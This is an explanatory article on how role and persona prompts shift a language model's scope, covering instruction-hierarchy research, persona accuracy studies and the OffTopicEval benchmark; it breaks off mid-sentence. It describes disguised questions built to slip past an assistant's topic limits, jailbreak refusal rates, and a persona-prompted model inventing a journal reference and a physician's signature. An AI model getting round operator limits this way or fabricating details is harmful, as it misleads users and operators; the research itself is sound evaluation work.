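# How role and persona framing changes what a language model treats as in scope

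## What a role prompt is, and four things it can put in or out of scope

A role prompt is text that gives a language model a job or an identity before it answers, such as "You are a pharmacist" or "You are the support agent of an airline". A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text until it can continue almost any text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. Most companies that offer an assistant write instructions for an existing general model, so the same model can book flights on one website and explain tax forms on another. Besides changing the model's tone, a role might lead it to decline a question that it would otherwise answer, leave out a warning, draw on different facts, or take a step that nobody asked for.

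### How a role reaches the model

The chat application assembles a conversation into a single text and sends it to the model. The system prompt comes first. The operator (the company or developer who deploys the model) usually writes it, and it sets the assistant's job and rules. The user's message follows. Markers that users never see open the system prompt, the user's turn, and finally the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. When the user writes again, the application resends the whole text with the new message at the end. In OpenAI's May 2024 format, which survives in the repost *0509 model spec*, the application, not the model, always sets the label that identifies a message's sender.

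The operator's words are more binding than the user's mostly because the model is trained to treat them that way. A label alone is not enough. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on examples of the priority order worked far better than writing the order into the system prompt, with priority 0 for the system message, 10 for user messages and 20 for instructions inside images or audio. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a written statement of the order brought no noticeable improvement.

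*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one method for such training. A second language model rewrites half of the user messages so that part of each message conflicts with the system prompt that comes with it. The model in training earns a reward when it follows the system prompt, rejects the conflicting part and still helps with the rest of the message. The other half of the messages contain no conflict, and the model should follow instructions as usual.

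*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule formally. It numbers the sources of instructions L0, L1, L2 and so on, with L0 the highest. For any i < j, if an instruction at Lj conflicts with one at Li, the model must follow the one at Li; if the two are compatible, it follows both. With five levels (platform rules, the operator's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs), the model has ten pairs of levels to get right.

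The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a role alone often creates none. Suppose the system prompt reads "You are a travel-booking assistant" and the user asks about a medicine. If the operator had added "Answer only questions about bookings", that instruction would conflict with the user's request and the model should decline. With only the job title, the model has to infer whether the operator meant to exclude the question. A role affects scope mostly in cases like this, where the instructions leave something unspecified. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the ranking of instructions, called the Chain of Command, also covers such cases.

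Models do not reliably follow the ranking even where it applies. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found inconsistent priorities even in simple formatting conflicts. Those models date from early 2025, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes models that give the user's request too much weight. A role in a system prompt therefore strongly influences how a model behaves but does not guarantee it.

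### Frames, roles and questions

*Frame*, the broadest term here, means whatever in a prompt, apart from the request, tells the model who it is, whom it serves or in what capacity someone is asking. A *role* is a job or function, such as tax adviser or support agent. A *persona* is a fuller identity, with traits, a history or a name. Much of the literature treats roles and personas as the same thing. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) merges "profile", "capacity", "role" and "persona" into one category, and *PromptPrism* (2025) lists "role assumption (persona)" as a single item. The difference still matters for scope because, unlike a job title, a birth date of 1790 implies that there is a great deal the character cannot know.

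Users frame requests too, often without meaning to. A *direct first-person question*, such as "What would you do?", asks the model to answer for itself. In a *first-person account*, the user describes a situation as their own ("I did this") rather than as someone else's. Researchers vary whether an account is first-person partly to look for *sycophancy*, which is agreement with the user's stated view against the evidence or the model's own knowledge.

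In an *oracular question*, the user asks the model for an interpretation, judgement, decision or script on a personal matter, such as "Should I leave him?" Asking "What do people usually weigh up before they separate?" is not oracular, because the user is seeking material for their own judgement. In an *oracular response*, the model supplies the verdict or script outright. An oracular question doesn't always get an oracular response, since the model can reply to "Should I leave him?" with questions of its own.

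"Oracular" can also describe a prompt that tells the model it is an all-knowing authority ("You are an oracle and you are never wrong"). Here I call that an "all-knowing persona" and use "oracular" only for the user's question and the answer to it. I separate the two because a user can ask for a verdict without assigning a persona, and a model with an all-knowing persona may get only routine questions, such as train times.

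### The four kinds of scope

*Scope* is what the model treats as belonging to the task. "Treats" refers to what the model does, and implies nothing about beliefs behind it. Scope has four kinds:

- Requests: a cooking assistant gets a question about a tax deadline, and answers it or declines.
- Knowledge: a model in the part of a medieval monk explains a fever with or without mention of bacteria.
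- Considerations: a user asks for the cheapest flight, and the model does or does not mention that the stopover requires a visa.
- Actions: a model with access to a user's files gets the instruction to tidy a folder, and either deletes the duplicates or asks first.

The tax question in the first example is an *out-of-domain request*: a harmless request that falls outside the job a system prompt assigns.

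These kinds differ in how easily an observer can detect a change. A refusal is visible on the screen, and a deleted file is obvious to anyone who checks the folder. An observer can find a missing consideration only by comparing the answer with what the same model writes under another frame. Knowledge and considerations are also easy to confuse. If the model leaves out the visa but explains the rule correctly as soon as the user asks, it had the knowledge, and the frame (or something else) kept the consideration out of the answer.

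### One question in five versions

In an invented example, a user writes: "I take a tablet every day for my blood pressure. On Friday I fly to Lisbon for ten days. Should I stop taking it before the trip?" The table compares frames using five versions of the prompt. Its last column lists possibilities, not findings.

| Version | What changes in the prompt | What could differ in the answer |
|---|---|---|
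| No system prompt | Nothing; the question stands alone | This is the baseline. The model could answer, ask which medicine it is, or send the user to a doctor |
| Travel-booking role | System prompt: "You are the booking assistant of a travel agency" | The model could decline the question, or answer only the travel side of it, such as packing tablets in hand luggage |
| Pharmacist role | System prompt: "You are a pharmacist" | The model could ask for the drug and dose, use more detailed drug knowledge, or raise the risks of stopping suddenly |
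| Direct first-person question | The user adds "What would you do?" | The model could point out that it takes no medicine, or give a firmer recommendation than it otherwise would |
| Demand for a verdict | The user adds "Just tell me yes or no" | The model could drop every condition and give one word, or refuse the format |

Some versions of the prompt could change the answer in either direction. A pharmacist knows more about blood-pressure tablets than a travel agent, so the pharmacist role could make the answer fuller and more definite. But pharmacists also refer patients back to the doctor who prescribed the drug, and a model that imitates this habit could be more guarded than it was with no role. "Just tell me yes or no" asks for both a decision and a very short answer, so either request could explain a missing warning.

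The table leaves out actions, the fourth kind of scope, because the assistant can't take any in a plain chat. If the booking assistant had a tool that changes reservations, it might offer to postpone the flight until the user has spoken to a doctor, or postpone it without asking.

### Real system prompts mix roles with limits

Real system prompts contain much more than the single sentence in the table's travel-booking example. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts from companies' official releases and popular public repositories. Of these, 1,107 configure a chatbot for one specific purpose, and the other 202 belong to general products or adaptable tools. The researchers coded 41 prompts by hand, then used a language-model tool to propose and group themes across the whole set, and arrived at seven topics. One is role and identity,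 and another is capabilities and domain, which includes statements of what the assistant can and cannot do. All seven topics appeared in both groups of prompts, but the role topic matched over 40% of text segments in the single-purpose group and over 25% in the general group.

The example prompts in Neumann and colleagues' paper show how closely roles and limits are linked. One sentence introduces an accountant for US citizens abroad who assists expatriates "with financial and legal guidance", which sets the job, clientele and field. Other limits appear under different topics, with a ban on medical, financial or legal advice under compliance and a line making image description the assistant's sole purpose under communication style.

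Other collections also pair a role with constraints. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt for a start-up consultant in which "Role and Goal" is followed immediately by "Constraints". Mao and colleagues analysed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, and illustrate them with a music recommender whose template has a role, a task, constraints and an output format. Constraints were among the four most common components in their set.

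It is harder to say how often a single prompt contains both a role and limits, because Neumann and colleagues scored each topic separately and their rates don't give the overlap. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) provides a collection of about 57,500 prompts from public code that someone could use to count it. The collection splits each prompt into instructions of 42 kinds, including "role specification", and separately marks negative instructions. The pairing looks common so far, but that rests more on definitions and examples than on a count.

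In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 mostly leaked prompts from 62 vendors. Identity and persona made up only 2.9% of the words they classified, while text about tools and procedures made up 58%. The 2.9% is not directly comparable with the 40% in the single-purpose chatbots, because the two figures measure different things. Patsakis and colleagues studied mostly long commercial prompts and assigned each paragraph wholly to its dominant category, so a role sentence inside a paragraph about tools was not counted as identity. Their classifier was also rough, with 35 of 48 sampled blocks correct. Prompts for narrow assistants had the highest share of prohibitions of any type, with negative commands making up 36.9% of all commands, against 29.0% for coding agents. The study covered only the text of the prompts and did not test how any model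 behaves under them.

This makes the effect of a role hard to isolate. A deployed travel assistant differs from the same model without a system prompt in its job title, field, prohibitions, tools and tone all at once. If the assistant declines to answer the question about the tablets, the cause may be the title or a later line in the prompt that restricts the assistant to bookings.

Users rarely see any of this text. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people who had used conversational AI, and 89% wanted to see system prompts in at least some situations. One participant became curious about the prompt when an assistant refused an innocent request. Of the seven topics, participants were least comfortable with instructions about role and identity, which averaged 2.39 on a five-point scale where lower means more comfortable. They were most comfortable with rules on safety and compliance, which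 averaged 1.76. Even the role score is on the comfortable side of the midpoint, and each participant saw only three topics, so each average rests on fewer than 50 people. Some participants explained their discomfort, including one who found it "weird" that the system "is treated like a role player".

### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled comparisons are the most direct way to find out what a frame does. In a *paired design*, the researcher runs every item under each frame with all else fixed, so each item is its own control. For example, the researcher would give one model all five versions of the tablet question many times, and do the same with a few hundred other questions. A consistent difference is then an effect of the changed words, at least for those models and items. The effect may not carry over to real products, because their prompts contain much else. Many such studies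 also rely on a *judge model*, a language model that scores or labels the other models' answers, and its errors affect the results.

Unlike experiments, usage records (logs of real conversations) show how often people ask for a verdict, what they ask about, and what answers they get. But they are weak evidence of cause. People who write "just tell me yes or no" may be more worried than others or have simpler questions, and either could explain a difference in the answers they get.

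An incident report can show that something happened at least once outside the laboratory, sometimes with consequences that no experimenter would risk. It can't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody writes up the conversations in which the assistant behaved well, and it seldom shows what would have happened under a different prompt.

Researchers can measure the numerical states inside a model as it processes a prompt, to see whether and where "You are a pharmacist" changes them. If they then alter a state directly and the answer changes, they have evidence that the state helps produce the answer. This helps them decide between rival explanations of why frames work. However, they need access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial products rarely give to outsiders.

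## Experiments that give the same task with and without a role

The simplest experiments compare answers to a question with and without a single added sentence, such as "You are a lawyer". Early experiments measured little besides accuracy. More recent ones score longer answers on several qualities, which shows more clearly what a role adds to an answer and what it removes.

### Does a role make answers more accurate?

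In *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested 162 roles on three small open models. The models answered 2,457 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as friend or mother. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a fireman"). The control prompt contained only the question.

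Adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the control. Expertise probably had little to do with it, because occupations that matched the subject of a question did no better overall than occupations that didn't, and telling the model whom it was talking to worked better than telling it who it was. If a bare question was a poor prompt for these models, almost any extra sentence could have helped.

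Zheng and colleagues revised their 2023 paper in 2024 under a new title, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They concluded that personas in system prompts do not improve performance, the opposite of what they had reported in 2023.

Other papers of the period disagreed with one another too, partly because of their designs. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, and some had no condition without a persona. The team then asked what a persona ought to do to accuracy, and set three requirements:

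- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no persona. The measure is the difference in accuracy, M(expert) − M(no persona).
- An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should change nothing. The measure is the same difference, taken for whichever irrelevant persona does worst.
- A relevant detail should move accuracy in the expected direction, so that a "graduate" outscores someone "uneducated". The measure is the rank correlation between the expected order and the observed one, which runs from −1 to 1.

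They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, with a total of 21,575 questions. Expert personas rarely lowered accuracy. Accuracy held steady or rose on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and how narrow the expert's field was, but it held steady far more often than it rose. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with gains on 37% of tasks and no losses when the persona was an expert in a fairly specific field. When the persona was an expert in a very narrow field, Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22% of tasks and gained on half as many.

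Irrelevant details did more harm. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. With the worst name or colour, accuracy fell significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the harm of a typical name, since one of the twelve will look bad by chance alone. But a regression across all the models and tasks also showed a significant average drop for names and colours, so chance can't explain the whole effect. Larger models were no more robust. An instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the models with 70 billion parameters or more and tended to make the smaller ones worse.

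Irrelevant persona details can lower accuracy, which complicates any study of scope. A model that does worse at algebra after reading about a persona's favourite colour can't have treated algebra as outside the persona's job, because a favourite colour has nothing to do with algebra. So if a travel-booking role lowers accuracy on a medical question, the cause may be the travel job or just the presence of an unrelated sentence. Separating the two requires a comparison with an irrelevant persona.

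The education personas bear more directly on scope, because they test whether a role can stop a model from using knowledge it has. The largest Llama and Gemma models often did worse with less educated personas, and their accuracy followed the expected order on 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller models, and Qwen models of every size, mostly showed no reliable order. Across all nine models, each step up in education raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 3.5 points from "uneducated" to "graduate level", so the "uneducated" persona suppressed very little of the models' knowledge.

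In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested six models on graduate-level questions and found that expert personas did not improve factual accuracy.

A multiple-choice test can't show much about scope, because the question supplies every option and the model answers with a single letter, so it has no room to add or omit a warning.

### Knowledge tests, written answers and refusals

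Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried to explain the mixed results by asking when a model learns each skill. A model learns facts in pretraining, the first stage of training. It learns tone, format and refusal later, when developers train it to follow instructions. A persona is itself an instruction, so on this account it should strengthen the skills learned later and interfere with recalling facts.

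The team tested six fairly small models with 12 personas. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics or writing, and the other four described a general way of behaving, such as that of a critic or a safety monitor. Each persona came in three lengths, from one short sentence to a description of about 150 tokens (roughly a hundred words). Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest.

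This drop may reflect the scoring method rather than lost knowledge. The models wrote no answers in this test. Instead, the researchers computed how probable each of the letters A, B, C and D was as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable letter as the answer. Under this scoring, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social-science questions, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The persona for that subject was a "genuinely helpful" assistant rather than a social scientist, and the same description lowered the model's score by only about six points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects. The description therefore seems unlikely to have made the model's knowledge of social science inaccessible. It more probably changed the probabilities of the letters, perhaps because the model was now more likely to begin with a sentence.

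Errors also appeared in written answers. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model correctly counted 35 favourable outcomes out of 36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one. The answer without a persona scored 9 out of 10, and the mathematician's scored 1.5.

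That question comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks in eight categories. A judge model marks the answers from 1 to 10. In the main comparison, long expert personas raised marks in five categories, including extracting information from text (+0.65) and science and engineering (+0.60), but lowered them in coding (−0.65), humanities and mathematics. These differences are uncertain because each category has only ten tasks, and they vary widely between models. With matched expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 7.23 to 7.46, Qwen2.5-7B's hardly changed, and Mistral-7B's fell from 8.74 to 7.16. Mistral-7B's marks fell even in writing and role-play, where the theory predicts gains.

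The evidence that personas change refusals is firmer. The long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate on a set of jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) from 53.2% to 70.9%. This changes which requests the model treats as in scope, although the persona comes close to an instruction to refuse. Two models that developers had retrained on another model's reasoning refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues think the retraining erased the models' tendency to refuse, and infer that a persona can amplify only tendencies that remain after training.

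In the same two models, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever expertise it described. This is probably because any long text at the start of the prompt triggered the step-by-step reasoning that the models had learned in retraining. A random persona is a useful control because an experimenter who tested only the science expert on science questions would have credited the expertise.

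PRISM, a method built by Hu and colleagues, aims to apply a persona only to questions where it helps. The model generates questions that suit each persona and answers them with and without it. It then compares each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and counts a win for the persona only if the persona's answer wins both times. The researchers train a small add-on to imitate the winning answers without the persona text, and a switch that turns the add-on on or off for each question. The switch had no labels separating MMLU questions from safety prompts, but in Qwen2.5-7B it turned the add-on on for about 6% of the former and 73% to 78% of the latter. The model's accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7%, and its overall score rose slightly, from 71.8 to 73.5.

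### What a role adds to a longer answer

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions instead of using multiple choice. The questions were for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions: with no role, with a one-line title such as "You are an expert economist", and with a longer role description that software picked from the 38 by one of two methods. The simpler method picked the description closest in meaning to the question. The better method used closeness in meaning to make a shortlist, from which a second model chose. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which condition it came from.

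The average scores were almost the same, at 4.390 with no role and 4.382 with the best-chosen role, but expertise depth rose from 3.638 to 3.923 and clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.054 to 4.005. The answers written with a role were longer, and the researchers who read them often found extra caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations.

The loss of clarity may come partly from the wording of the prompts, since Xiao and colleagues wrote the role descriptions to encourage professional terminology. The one-line title reduced clarity much less (to 4.716). It also lowered the safety score slightly, from 4.693 to 4.626, whereas the best-chosen description raised it to 4.809. Any added caution therefore seems to come from the content of the longer descriptions rather than from the job title alone.

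The effect of a role also depended on the kind of question. On questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, answers with the best-chosen role scored higher than answers with no role (4.403 versus 4.376). On questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, they scored lower (4.319 versus 4.435), and the difference was about four times as large. By subject, answers with the role scored higher in medicine and psychology and lower in the other four.

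A mark for depth shows that an answer seemed more expert to the judge, but not what the answer contained. The study also used one answering model and one judge model, and no human raters checked the judge's marks. Judge models may give higher marks to long, professional-sounding text.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, give the most detailed account of how a role changes the answers themselves. They started with real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and then given it a substantial task. They paired each conversation with a copy that had only the role removed, and discarded any task that depended on the role. To both versions they added the same one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models answered, and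 one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, also played the user in every conversation, continuing it for up to five turns. On the first turn, the two versions differ only in the role, but on later turns the user's messages can differ too, because the simulated user responds to the model's answers.

A judge model scored both answers against the same checklist of yes-or-no questions, which another prompt had generated from the version of the task without the role. The share of items passed became a score from 1 to 5. "Expert depth" includes trade-offs, unusual cases and what to deal with first. "Non-fabrication" falls when an answer contains statistics, names or citations with no support in the conversation. The last column of the table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

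| Model | Expert depth, without → with role | Non-fabrication, without → with role | All constraints met, without → with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
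| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

Depth rose clearly in six of the eight models. Llama-3.3-70B's small rise could be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change. With a role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also produced slightly less complete documents and code, while the other seven models produced more complete ones. Part of the gain in depth comes from longer answers. Among the Qwen models, whose answers grew most, the rise of 0.97 shrinks to 0.46 in pairs of similar length. The judge was Qwen3.5-397B again, so Ji and colleagues had three models from other companies rescore 200 of the pairs. All three gave higher depth scores to answers with the role, though Claude Opus 4.8's scores were only very slightly higher (+0.05). On correctness,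 two of the four judges scored the answers with the role slightly higher and two scored them lower.

Expert depth is the measure in these experiments that bears most directly on considerations, the third of the four kinds of scope. The checklist contains points that a good answer to the plain question should cover. When the model covers more of them with a role, it must have been able to make those points but left them out of the answer it gave without one. Clarity and accuracy are less direct measures, because clarity is a matter of style and an accuracy score doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it.

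In one of the team's examples, adding a role brought new considerations into the answer. A user asked for a framework and Python code to predict and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a standard prediction pipeline that would suit almost any disease. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it dealt with the rarity of septic patients in the data and suggested a way to show clinicians why the program flagged a patient. It also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, the usual treatment for sepsis, can cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

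A data scientist could be expected to suggest the methods for rare cases and for explaining predictions, but the warning about fluids is medical. Perhaps any expert role makes the model treat the task as professional work and include whatever a professional project would need. Or the answer with the role may have covered more only because it was longer. A third version with an unrelated role, such as "as a lawyer", would help decide between these explanations, but Ji and colleagues did not include one.

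Instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 points in every model, the most uniform result in the table. This result doesn't depend on a judge, and controlling for answer length hardly changes it. Compliance fell most for constraints that apply throughout the text, such as forbidden words, required keywords and length limits, and less for titles and section labels.

Another example suggests how this happens. A user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern) to find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As "an analyst", it introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a note that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. The introduction and the note both contained commas. Here the role seems to have enlarged the job from supplying a pattern to presenting one professionally,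 and the model applied the ban only to the pattern.

A role may also lead a model to add more unsupported specifics, though the evidence for this is less certain. The average change in non-fabrication is small, and it disappears once the researchers control for length. The difference is clearer in direct comparisons, where a judge choosing the better grounded of two answers picked the one with the role only 22% to 36% of the time across the six models with such data. This is probably because a role makes the model write more, and more specifically, which gives it more chances to make something up. In the largest Qwen model, about a third of the failures were unsupported statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. An invented statistic is just as harmful to the user when the answer's length explains it.

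In a third example, the model was asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. It refused when it had no role. As a "medical researcher", it wrote the study, including scan findings, and later in the conversation supplied a journal reference and the signature of a named physician at a named hospital. None of these had any basis in the conversation. The depth score rose from the lowest possible to the highest, and the non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6.

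Such details can also persist. When the judge considered the whole conversation so far, non-fabrication in all four Qwen models fell by 7 to 8 percentage points from the first turn to the second and had not recovered by the fifth.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures, which can diverge even within a single experiment. With a role, Gemini 3 Flash gave answers with more expert depth, but it met all the constraints on 60% of prompts, compared with 89% without one. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about roles depending on which of these they measured. A multiple-choice test would reveal little about either, because its answers don't show depth and have hardly any format to violate.

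The studies also use the word "role" for quite different texts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one sentence with a single attribute. Xiao and colleagues used descriptions that encouraged specialist language, while Ji and colleagues used whatever role the user had chosen, often just a job title. A long description can lead a model to add caution or jargon because it includes instructions to do so, which reveals little about what the model infers from the job alone.

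The effect of a role or persona also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth from roles that helped GPT-5.4, and Mistral-7B scored lower with personas that slightly helped Llama-3.1-8B. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally tests whether a persona's effect can be measured on one model and adjusted for another. The personas were kinds of people, such as someone with a high or low tolerance for risk, and the models were asked for opinions, decisions and social judgements. The study therefore doesn't measure scope, but its method would work for any effect of a frame.

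Every question offered two answers, A and B. For each persona, the researchers computed the log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the model favours A. The effect of an attribute is the difference in log odds between two prompts that differ only in that attribute. For example, if the odds of choosing A are 3 to 1 for a risk-taker and 1 to 1 for a cautious person, the effect of risk tolerance on that question is log 3 − log 1, or about 1.1.

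The team measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text, and the same model after further training. The simplest theory is that further training multiplies every effect by the same factor g, so an effect x in the base model becomes g·x in the trained one. The alternative gives each attribute its own multiplier for each type of question. The researchers fitted both versions on 181 questions and used them to predict the effects on 45 new ones.

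Separate multipliers predicted significantly better in two of the seven pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, under the strictest test. The improvement was modest. They accounted for 3.1 percentage points more of the squared size of the effects in OLMo-3 and 1.3 more in Qwen2.5. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effects of 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. So the further training changed which personal details mattered as well as how strongly the model responded to them.

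These patterns did not carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair, adjusted their overall strength to suit another, and predicted that pair's effects. In 40 of the 42 possible transfers, the predictions were less accurate than those from a single multiplier fitted to the target pair, and in 29 they were significantly less accurate. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. Nobody has run the same test on expert roles or on much larger models, but the differences between the models in the table above also suggest that effects don't carry over from one model to another.

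After the researchers reworded a prompt, newly fitted multipliers worked better than the old ones even within the same model pair, and this held for all six pairs tested. The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but mostly because they shared an average. Once the researchers subtracted that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt, or the country in which the questions were set, often left the old pattern useful. A company that has measured what "You are a pharmacist" does to its assistant would therefore be wise to measure it again after switching models or rewriting the sentence.

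## Experiments with assistants assigned a single job

The prompt "You are a lawyer" asks a model to answer in a certain capacity. Companies often also want a role to limit what the model helps with. A bank, for example, may want an assistant that answers questions about accounts and declines to help with chemistry homework. Researchers can ask such an assistant unrelated questions and count how many it declines, but whether it should decline depends on its system prompt. The prompt may contain a *stated limit*, such as "Answer only questions about bookings", or leave the model to infer an *implied limit* from the job.

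### What developers want a model to infer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example of an implied limit. A developer's prompt introduces the assistant as a recipe app's agent that provides recipes and culinary advice, and sets no rule about other topics. A user then asks for the latest sports news. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant gives cooking as its area of expertise and offers to help with a recipe instead.

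Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, a user's request can conflict with the wording of the developer's instructions or with the intent behind them. The model should judge that intent by considering the context and the plausible goals of the developer, the user and third parties. OpenAI counts the sports question as a violation of the spirit of the developer's instructions, so the job description alone is enough reason to decline.

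The *Model Spec* also tells models never to refuse a request unless the ranking of instructions requires it, so much depends on how broadly a model interprets its job. Sports news is clearly outside the scope of a recipe app, but a user might also ask whether chicken left out overnight is safe to eat, or which wine goes with it. The developer probably wouldn't mind the model answering either question, and might be unhappy if it refused the first. The sports example doesn't help much with such cases, so the model has to rely on the general instruction to consider what the developer would want.

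This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The entries for those updates don't mention off-topic requests, but both updates included minor edits that OpenAI did not itemise.

In *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It wants Claude to find the best action where no rule fits, and to help in a way that reflects care for the "deep interests and intentions" of the people it serves, both operators and users. It also criticises a "refuse-if-in-doubt" style of help. When a system prompt neither covers nor forbids a request, these principles call for Claude to judge what the operator would want, and they count against refusing just because the prompt doesn't mention it.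 A recipe assistant built on Claude could follow them by declining the sports question and answering the one about the chicken.

Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. This makes implied limits hard to test. If the operator doesn't state what they want in the prompt, a researcher who marks an answer as wrong is guessing what the operator wanted.

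### How OffTopicEval works

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this difficulty by specifying what the operator wants in the system prompt. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, each with a single purpose. For example, BankHelper explains how to check a balance or activate a card, BookingBot helps travellers find accommodation, and CareCompanion helps patients prepare for medical visits and manage their medicines.

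These prompts are long. BankHelper's has eight parts:

- an opening that gives the assistant's name, its purpose and some things it is not, such as a financial adviser
- its primary role
- the behaviour it may engage in
- the behaviour it must avoid, including giving unrelated information
- rules for resisting users who try to talk it out of its instructions
- a fixed sentence of apology for anything outside its scope
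- examples of good answers and refusals
- a summary that repeats the main rules.

Lei and colleagues took their out-of-domain questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions used in several of the experiments on expert roles. They left out subjects such as moral disputes, where the answer is partly a matter of opinion. For each remaining question, a small model read the system prompt of one randomly chosen assistant and judged whether the question belonged to that assistant's field. Finally, the researchers kept only questions with fewer than 30 words, including the answer options. This left 3,351 questions, which they put to all 21 assistants.

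The relevance check was rather loose. A question that is irrelevant to BankHelper may be closer to CareCompanion's work, and the final set includes questions on nutrition and clinical knowledge. But this probably had little effect on the results, since several models refused over 99% of the set.

ChatGPT wrote the in-domain questions. It read each assistant's system prompt and wrote 50 multiple-choice questions that a user might ask that assistant. They included requests for definitions or exceptions, questions about how a process works, and short scenarios. Three people then classified each question as in or out of the assistant's domain, and the researchers replaced any that the three disagreed on. This gives 1,050 questions in English across the 21 assistants.

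Lei and colleagues also made disguised versions of the out-of-domain questions. A language model rewrote each question for each assistant so that it looked like part of that assistant's normal work, without changing the information requested. A second model compared the rewritten questions with the originals and classified 98.55% of them as having the same core content.

Five models also scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the disguised BankHelper versions of the questions than on the originals. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, fell from 83.5% to 71.3%. So even when a disguise gets a question past the assistant's limits, the user is more likely to receive a wrong answer. Irrelevant names and colours had a similar effect on accuracy, though the disguises added much longer text, and put it in the user's message.

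### How the score works

An assistant can fail by answering questions it should decline or by turning away its own customers. Lei and colleagues combined the two failures into one score. Let A be the percentage of in-domain questions that the model accepts, and R the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised out-of-domain questions. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R:

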